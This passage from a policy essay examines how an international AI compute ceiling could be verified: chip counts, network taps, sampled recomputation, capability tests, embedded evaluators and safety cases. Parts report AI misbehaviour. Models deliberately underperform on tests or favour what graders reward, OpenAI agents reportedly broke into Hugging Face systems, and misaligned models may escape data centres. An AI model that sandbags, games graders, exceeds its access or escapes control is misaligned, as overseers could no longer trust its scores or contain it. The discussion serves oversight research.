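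Even a small percentage can mean a lot of chips. The commenter gave the group's median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work). According to a reply, this was the figure before accounting for detection. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025.

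Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), for 2024 only, ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

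Neither organisation was testing the 98.5 per cent figure. Both worked from outside, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes a search with both governments' backing and access to company records. China could also declare smuggled chips once a deal made it worthwhile. Still, the estimates show how little anyone knows at present, since the gap between Epoch AI's low and high figures is about two-thirds of its estimate of China's whole stock. If a chip has been resold several times, the manufacturer's records may show only the first buyer.

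The size of the legal trade is also uncertain. Most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes all its figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats that question as unanswered and tries to count every chip China has obtained. A companion article works backwards from the compute that Chinese models need.

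The AI Futures Project treats its 98.5 per cent figure as provisional. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and the group says it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them. It was correcting and updating its supplements as late as September 2026, according to the Japanese website Timewell. The figure comes from a model in which capable investigators get the access they need. That is believable for chips that went straight from the factory to a large data centre, but much less so for chips that have changed hands.

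### Monitored data centres

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection of monitored data centres could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure no declared chip leaves. They would see machines, cables and the people who come and go, while code, models and customer data would stay private. The host would still have to let foreign officials into some of its most sensitive buildings.

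Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, also proposes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the inspection equipment for as long as it runs. Seals that show tampering help, but Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that they will work against a highly capable state. Because an inspector might be a spy, the host could insist on mixed teams whose members watch one another.

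Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. An inspector could learn roughly where the chip is without entering the building. Each chip would need a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need stronger protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

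Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so a treaty needs a size threshold below which sites are not monitored. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may need to monitor relatively small data centres. MIRI's draft treaty sets the threshold much lower, at 16 H100s. Some chips may never enter a monitored site. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

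### Running models without training them

The last check is the hardest because the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Electricity use is easy to measure, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be a poor guide to what the chips were doing if the host wanted to mislead inspectors.

They find it more promising to limit the traffic between groups of chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters would produce about 200 gigabytes of corrections at each step if every correction took two bytes. A finished model mostly receives and returns text, and a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a narrow connection to the outside. The group could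 still serve customers efficiently but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

The inspector only has to check the cables and the equipment that restricts them, so the host can keep all its code secret. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work with minor changes to existing technology. Plan A would also make connections so slow that an AI system would need decades to copy itself out of a data centre.

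The AI Futures Project would like to see the capacity to convert existing data centres so that they can run models but not train them, and says parts of this work are in progress. Conversion would suit a moving ceiling well, because most chips could keep earning money while inspectors concentrated on the few sites allowed to train. It would be less useful if developers learned to train over slow connections, or came to gain more capability from the compute used to run a model than from training it.

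### Recomputing a sample of the work

Inspectors might need to know more than whether a large training run is under way. To check the rule that only older models may help with AI research, for example, they would need to know which model did which task. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the compute that went into a model, are not enough to verify compliance with rules like this. Inspectors would need evidence of individual tasks, which the host wants to keep private.

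Hashes offer a way around this. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, a different file almost certainly produces a different one, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fitting every data cable between a data centre and the outside world with a network tap, a device that copies the cable's traffic. The taps would calculate hashes of everything that passed. Later, an auditor could pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The host could not substitute an innocent file, because the hashes would not match.

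Cankaya's draft describes a complete inspection system built around such taps. When a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre, the taps record hashes of the question and the answer along with all the other traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host stores the original data. Later, the inspector selects a random sample that includes this exchange. The host feeds the question, the answer and details of the model into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers run the model again to check that it gives the same answer, then check whether the rules allow this use. If every check succeeds, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

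Neither government has to trust the other's computers, because the host, the inspector and a third party each supply their own set, and no result leaves the sealed area unless all three agree. The host also sees everything that goes to the inspector. Cankaya thinks governments would accept such a system more readily if it cost less than a tenth, and ideally less than a hundredth, as much as the hardware it monitors. For Colossus, whose hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, those limits would be $700 million and $70 million.

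Running the same model twice can give different results, because computers round numbers as they calculate and a different order of operations can change the rounding. Cankaya claims that exact repetition is possible if the host records the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with software that still needs to become more efficient.

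Inspectors can check a small sample and still have a good chance of catching a dishonest host. If a share p of the records is false, and checking a false record always exposes it, the chance P that n random checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspectors need 300 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that has falsified 1 per cent of its records, and 3,000 checks if it has falsified 0.1 per cent. Cankaya points out that these numbers stay the same however much compute the inspectors monitor. But the same percentage represents more compute in a larger system: 0.1 per cent is the work of ten chips in a system of 10,000, and of 10,000 chips in a system of ten million. Inspectors would need about three million checks to have the same chance of detecting ten chips' worth of false records among ten million chips.

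Training is harder to check than running a finished model. For a finished model, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the taps only have to record the modest traffic in and out. A training run may occupy a whole data centre, in which case inspectors would need to treat the entire site as one unit or tap its internal cables, which carry far more data. Each training step also builds on the one before, so repeating a step to check it requires a copy of the unfinished model from just before that step.

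False alarms are a political problem as well as a technical one. A hash can fail to match because of a faulty component or a software error. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they accept every excuse, cheating becomes less risky. Cankaya wants long testing to find out which errors are normal, and an agreed procedure for deciding whether each mismatch came from a fault or from malice. The draft leaves that procedure for others to design.

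### Accounting for every hour

Inspectors who check only the recorded work would miss any work the chips did that nobody recorded. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the host keep a register of what its chips do, so that inspectors can work out whether the time not accounted for in the register would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a monitored data centre has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which the host can account for 7 million. According to MIRI's figures, 16 H100s perform about 10²² operations in a week, so the missing 200,000 chip-hours could supply roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft prohibits training, but two such months would exceed it. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same monthly gap would take more than eleven years to add up to the limit. A lower ceiling therefore requires more complete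 accounts, so the first steps of a moving ceiling may be the hardest to verify.

### Security features in chips

Chips that could report on themselves would make much of this equipment unnecessary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes features that could report how much compute a job used while keeping its contents private. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that can run code approved by both sides without revealing either side's data to the other. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) thinks such areas could be a robust way to restrict and monitor AI systems, but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

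Another option is to add a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the host has declared, or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

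Cankaya advises against designing complex chips that both governments must trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to produce electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. There is also no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness. The draft therefore has both sides inspect only simple parts, such as the glass fibres that split a light signal, and compares the results of computers that each side trusts separately. This seems safer for a deal in the next few years because neither government has to accept the other's chips.

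### Employees as witnesses

Inspectors can also get information from employees of AI companies. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note strong precedent for both. In its proposals for American companies, the AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, if the penalties for lying were harsh. It would still prefer outside auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

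This would be harder to arrange between rivals, because someone who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project might be prosecuted for espionage. The AI Futures Project would like faster progress on reliable lie detectors, provided that developers work openly and no single company or government controls the technology.

### How ready the tools are

| Tool | State of development | Time still needed |
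|---|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras, interviews | Usable now | None, once the host grants access |
| Factory audits and customer records | Records and some sales controls exist; joint audits do not | Mainly a political decision |
| National intelligence | In use | None, but small sites are hard to find |
| Limits on network traffic | Suitable parts exist; some conversion work is in progress | Minor changes to existing technology |
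| Taps that record hashes | Ordinary taps are on sale; the treaty version is a design | Engineering and security tests |
| Recomputing a sample | Demonstrated on a small model | A facility that both sides trust |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Proposed | Under two years for one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Location reports from chips | Proposed | Better protection against tampering |
| Cryptographic proofs of the work | Research prototypes | Unknown |

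Network taps are a familiar technology. Cankaya reports that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network, and that roughly 100 American service providers have equipment for lawful interception. But no commercial tap calculates hashes as a treaty would require. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying taps for AI data centres and has run first experiments on wiping a machine's memory so that an outsider can verify it. Nobody has yet built the full system and had hostile experts attack it. Cankaya lists basic questions as still open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

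Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers by letting the host prove that it ran a certain model correctly without showing anyone the data. In one prototype that Cankaya cites, a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one chip about 28 days. That is fast enough for checking a sample, but the method does not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

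Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years, and that he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024. They thought the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first, although physical access could often substitute for missing technology. The two views are compatible if the first agreement requires little. One to two years seems reasonable for counting chips, guarding sites and limiting traffic between them, but optimistic for a system that recomputes individual tasks at every large data centre while withstanding the intelligence services of two great powers.

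### How cheaper training weakens the checks

All these methods work best while dangerous training needs a large data centre. Better algorithms shrink the necessary site, and so do better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. If a training run needs power P₀ today and the algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a run of the same length that reaches the same capability after t years needs

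P(t) = P₀ / (1.34 × g)ᵗ

A training run that occupies a 300-megawatt site like Colossus would need about 69 megawatts after five years of chip improvements alone. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the rate MIRI uses, it would need less than 0.3 megawatts, about as much as 240 households. Intelligence agencies could hardly find a site that small by its power supply, and far fewer missing chips would be enough to fill it.

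If Plan A's publication rules and other measures slowed algorithmic progress so that g fell to 1.5, the invented figure from the earlier example, the run would still need about 9 megawatts after five years. Checks on chips could therefore remain useful through much of the 2030s if the governments slowed algorithmic research, but perhaps only for a few years if they did not.

Records from monitored data centres lose less value over time. As long as the host keeps the original data, inspectors can re-examine old samples with better software, so a host that cheats today has to guess what later tools will find. This helps only with chips that were inside a monitored data centre.

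## Checking what a model can do

An inspector who checks chips and training runs learns how much compute went into a model, but not how capable the model is. If the two governments use capability tests to correct their compute limit, each has to test the other's finished but unreleased models.

Suppose a Chinese company has such a model, and China declares that it lies below the ceiling. American inspectors need to know that the model they test is the one the company uses. The company wants to keep its model from leaking, and the inspectors want the same for their test questions. The test also has to bring out everything the model can do. Scher and Thiergart regard authenticity and secrecy as fairly narrow engineering problems, but expect that developing effective tests will take long scientific work.

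### Keeping the model and the questions secret

The governments would first agree on what to test. The AI Futures Project proposes adding private tests to a public index. Each government could write its own questions for these tests, on agreed subjects, and keep them secret. The company cannot hand over the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who has them can run the model.

Secured machines could protect both the model and the test questions. Software approved by both sides would run inside the protected area of an Nvidia chip, where it would load the model, ask it the questions, mark the answers and release only the score. The chip would also calculate a hash of the model and sign it with a secret key. Inspectors could later compare this hash with that of the model running in a monitored data centre. The two would differ if the company had submitted a weaker model for the test.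 To tie the model to a declared training run, inspectors could repeat part of the run and check that it ends in the same hash.

But a hash changes if the company alters even a single number in the model, and companies often modify their models between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof log of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

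In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof of this kind was one to four years away. At the time, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 worked only on a single chip, and a large model needs several. Nvidia also had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. If existing chips turn out to have unfixable flaws, Scher and Thiergart think even these basic guarantees could take years.

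Simpler methods reveal more about what a model can do. Foreign inspectors could watch the developers run the tests, or the two governments could run them in a data centre that both trust. Once a model is on sale, inspectors can repeat the tests as ordinary customers and see whether the scores match. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing a model to test it. Intelligence agencies could look for signs that a country's businesses or armed forces are using far better AI than it has declared. But AI research and cyber operations might leave few such signs, and AI research is the use that matters most for the ceiling.

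Some of the best tests involve training a model further or examining its internal workings, which neither side would let the other's experts do freely. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two governments might jointly build an AI system that would do this work and report only the result. The system would have to be competent, hard to manipulate, and trusted by both sides.

Few of these methods have a track record between rival states. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Chinese models that were already available, so they did not need China's cooperation. Allies have gone further, and in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Institute for Progress wants national AI institutes to develop verification methods together and the American government to use its new AI dialogue with China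 to prepare verification measures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can use a model for their own research long before they sell it, so a test shortly before release may come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

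In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how models are trained and the resulting models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. He compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He immediately committed Anthropic to it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

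The first results show why access to unreleased models matters. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed test scores, training compute and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

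Before the assessment came out, Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as they used to. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that people who saw only the public models could defensibly claim that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

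That assessment was separate from Amodei's commitment, which Anthropic began to carry out in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

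OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, looking for models that try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering unfinished models, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs".

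This is narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

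These details would matter under a ceiling because evaluators can ask to test a model only if they know it exists, and the people most likely to mention it are employees whom nobody has approved in advance. Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

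In all these cases, the company chose its own evaluators. Placing a Chinese official at Anthropic, or an American one at DeepSeek, would be far harder. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show a Chinese official the architecture it withholds from METR. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a company. New, non-binding Chinese guidance lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk and asks developers to validate safety during training.

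Redactions would be another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. American readers may be willing to rely on METR's judgement, but the Chinese government has no reason to. The two states could instead form mixed teams, with each state choosing some of the evaluators. Every evaluator would see the evidence, but the teams would release only agreed conclusions. Each state would still have to accept that the other's evaluators will remember what they have seen.

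| Check | Tried so far | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | By American and British institutes | Yes, without cooperation |
| Joint tests before release | By American and British institutes | None publicly known |
| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic and OpenAI | None publicly known |
| Tests on secured machines | Parts of the technology exist | None publicly known |

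### Steps and measurement error

Even an honestly run test gives an inexact score. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a five-point step equals about four months of progress. Governments can enforce a step that small only if the error in a score is less than five points.

Suppose inspectors treat a score as a violation only when it is so far above the ceiling that a model exactly at the ceiling would have a 5 per cent chance of reaching it. Let s be the size of the step and σ the standard error of a score, which means that about two-thirds of measurements fall within σ of the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance D of catching a model that is a full step above the ceiling is

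D = Φ(s/σ − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Standard error of a score | 5-point step | 10-point step | 15-point step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2 points | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4 points | 35% | 80% | 98% |

With a standard error of two points, inspectors would miss one in five models that were four months of progress over the limit. With an error of four points, they would miss about two in three, and the governments would have to raise the limit by nearly a year's progress at each step for the check to be reliable.

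Testing a model on more questions reduces the error due to chance. If a model can solve 60 per cent of all problems of some kind, its score on 200 of them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and using 800 would halve that. But the choice of method can change a result far more than chance does, and extra questions do not reduce that effect.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The difference is more than ten times the chance error in the 200-question example. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. A treaty might well have to be based on the higher score, because a developer doing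 secret research would use the best software it had.

Time horizons vary even more. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on the method. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At the Institute for Progress's figure of roughly seven months per doubling, that is more than two and a half years of progress. Even at four months per doubling, it is a year and a half. If two governments agreed on a limit of 50 hours without specifying the method, one could conclude in good faith that this model was under the limit and the other that it was over.

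Combining many tests in an index reduces the influence of any one method, but the results are still open to dispute. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the second is right, two models with the same score may differ in real ability, and a limit based on such scores could fail to treat American and Chinese models alike, as it is supposed to.

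If 15 points a year was the earlier rate and the two indexes use the same scale, progress at 1.9 times that rate would cover a five-point step in about nine weeks, while METR's assessment took eleven. These figures don't show that a five-point step is too small, because they concern the rate of improvement, which is harder to measure than a single model's score. A ceiling would slow progress, but the governments would still have to finish testing well before the next model was ready.

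Thresholds also cause arguments when a result is close to the line. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had invited METR in and shared its private data. Rival governments would probably be much less forgiving about a result this close.

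### Drawing out what a model can do

Getting a model to show its abilities is called elicitation, and a test shows only what the testers manage to elicit. They may miss an ability because they lack time or compute, or because nobody has yet discovered a technique that would reveal it. A high score therefore proves that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Inspectors checking that a model is below a ceiling have to rely on low scores.

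A model can also become more useful after its last test without any change to its weights. Developers may give it better tools, more time to think or a better harness, as with GPT-6 Astra. Scher and Thiergart's log of changes would not show this if it covered only the model itself. Inspectors could apply the ceiling to the whole system, retest it at intervals, and leave a margin for improvements nobody has found yet. The margin would take up part of each step, which is another reason not to make the steps very small.

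Some tests stop being informative once models become too good at them. When a model scores 99.9 per cent, a far more capable one can hardly score higher. Harder tests solve this for a time, but the two governments would have to agree on them and work out how the new scores relate to the old. Problems that challenge the best human experts are also expensive to write, and checking a ceiling near expert level would require many of them. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Many important parts of research, such as choosing which experiment to run, are harder to mark.

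More troublingly, a model may deliberately perform below its ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it has learned to treat tests differently from real work. Apollo Research and OpenAI have studied this together and found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour, and that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses.

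The AI Futures Project's main remedy, further training on the tested tasks, has some experimental support. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless the user supplied a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Further training on a few good examples often recovered them. Training without good examples was less reliable, and people may be unable to write such examples once a model is better than those testing it. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced AI system has shown its full ability.

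Embedded evaluators could compare a model's test results with its ordinary work. If a model failed coding tests but wrote excellent code for the company's researchers, the evaluators would have reason to investigate. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will study models in internal use as well as in tests, and examine whether people could detect the relevant reasoning if a model were trying to undermine oversight.

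Employees' impressions are a weaker check. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little effort, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up a company by the same amount. Under a ceiling, employees would also know that a high estimate could delay their next model.

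The available remedies seem adequate for models somewhat below expert level, as long as inspectors can train the models further and watch them work. The remedies are least reliable near the top of Plan A's ceiling, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Total research transparency

Plan A therefore does not rely on tests alone. Under total research transparency, everyone can see roughly everything an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, model designs and measurements of how performance grows with compute. Anyone can also run any experiment those researchers can run. Planned Obsolescence lists the main exceptions as customer data, a small amount of other sensitive information, and the weights, which even the company's researchers cannot access directly.

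This would give each government a direct view of the other's algorithms, so officials would no longer have to guess how fast algorithmic efficiency was improving. They could see a new method when researchers first tried it on a small model, and work out what it might do in a large one before anyone trained one. Elicitation would also improve, because outsiders could run their own experiments in further training. Chinese engineers would have every reason to try hard to get the best possible performance out of an American model, as would American engineers with a Chinese one.

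Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, bases much of its case for transparency on experience there. For an earlier report on several AI companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to the risk that a company might lose control of its models. It could not make open requests, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the author's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Once more people could read the material, they quickly raised considerations that METR had missed.

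Rules would also be easier to enforce if competitors could see a company's training code. Many companies say they avoid putting "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, but an inspector would struggle to define how much is too much. Competitors could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of the rule, because they have the expertise to notice and a commercial reason to complain. If they could see the code, it would also be harder for a company to build a secret loyalty to itself into systems that governments depend on.

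Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead. China, which already relies on American algorithms, would gain more from the exchange. Amodei's September essay combines pacing with measures to protect the American lead, such as preventing the theft of model weights, so even a company leader who wants to slow down may well reject this part of Plan A.

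Openness could also speed up the progress that the ceiling is meant to control. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment on these grounds. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also acknowledged that his argument serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but that does not make it wrong. Published methods would reach countries outside the agreement and help covert projects as much as legal ones.

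The two governments could reduce the spread by showing research only to each other's inspectors. Outsiders would learn less, but each state would still reveal its secrets to its main rival, and far fewer experts would be looking for mistakes. Planned Obsolescence expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on third-party auditors, and is optimistic about how much embedded assessments could achieve.

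Auditors who can see all the research but report only on agreed questions seem the most realistic choice for a first agreement. The governments could ask them, for example, how much compute a company's latest methods save, and adjust the compute limit without learning the methods themselves. The governments would be less certain about capability than under total transparency, so they would have to set the ceiling lower.

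## Deciding when to raise the limit, and by how much

Even if inspectors could count every chip and test every model, the two governments would still have to decide when a higher ceiling is safe enough. Each published proposal covers part of that decision. Scher and colleagues set out who may change a limit, Plan A describes the evidence on safety, and Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the conditions that could trigger an increase.

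### One step from proposal to release

Suppose the ceiling is 170 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, backed by a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American company wants to train a better model. All the figures in this example are invented, including the nine-month timetable.

In the first month the company asks for a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It predicts that the new model will score 177, with a 90 per cent chance of a score between 174 and 180, so the proposed ceiling is 180. It gives inspectors its code and data, and lists the small changes it may want to make during training so that inspectors can approve them in advance. If the step goes ahead, Chinese companies may train up to the same limit.

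Over the next two months, the company argues that any model scoring up to 180 would be safe, and assessors from both countries look for flaws in its argument. Meanwhile, inspectors check chips, records and existing models on both sides. If they find a gap that nobody can explain, the increase is postponed.

In the fourth month the governments approve the step, refuse it or agree on a smaller one. If they approve it, they also write down which results would stop the training or block the release.

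Training takes three months. After each quarter of the run, inspectors test a saved copy of the unfinished model, and they can order a pause if it shows worrying abilities or behaviour. In the eighth month they test the finished model and compare its score with the prediction. If it scores 177 and the safety evidence still holds, the company may release it in the ninth month. If it scores 184, the company must seal it away, and the old limit applies again until both governments understand what happened.

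| Stage | Published basis | Invented for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Advance reports and pre-approved changes (Scher and colleagues) | A predicted range of scores |
| Evidence on safety | Safety cases (Plan A) | Assessors from both countries examining the same case |
| Compliance | Inspections (both plans) | A fresh check before every step |
| Decision | Consent of both states (Scher and colleagues) | Written stopping rules |
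| Training | Saved copies and pause orders (Scher and colleagues) | Tests after each quarter |
| Measurement | Tests that inform later limits (Scher and colleagues) | Comparison with the prediction |
| Release or rollback | Safety study before release (Plan A) | Sealing the model and restoring the old limit |

### What a safety case has to show

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured rationale for believing that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, later helped write Plan A. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it would not cause one even if it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

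The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker each time the ceiling rises. Once the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts, Plan A relies mainly on control. In Astral Codex Ten's description of the plan, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Guards search people entering or leaving the data centre for storage devices. Developers also deliberately build some misaligned models, under tight control, to see whether models at that level can hack or manipulate their way out.

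Experiments like these could be run before a step, so control is a practical basis for deciding whether to take it. If deliberately misaligned models at 170 points nearly escape, the governments have a good reason not to go to 180. But tests of a model at 170 cannot establish what one at 180 would do, so each step needs two safety cases. The first is made before training, when the new model does not exist yet, so it can rest only on the predicted range and the strength of the containment. The second is made before release and can use tests of the finished model.

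*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends similar checkpoints for a single national project, with a safety case before each new stage, risk thresholds that halt work, and a board that makes binding decisions. The United States and China would have no such board above them to settle the matter if they read the same safety case and reached opposite conclusions.

### Finke's four criteria

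Finke starts from a compute limit like MIRI's, signed by China and the NATO states. The limit rises when the parties meet a relaxation condition, and a large enough increase would effectively end the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys specifies what success would end it. They mostly deal with members who want to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

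- Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the limit in place.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it, using evidence they all trust.
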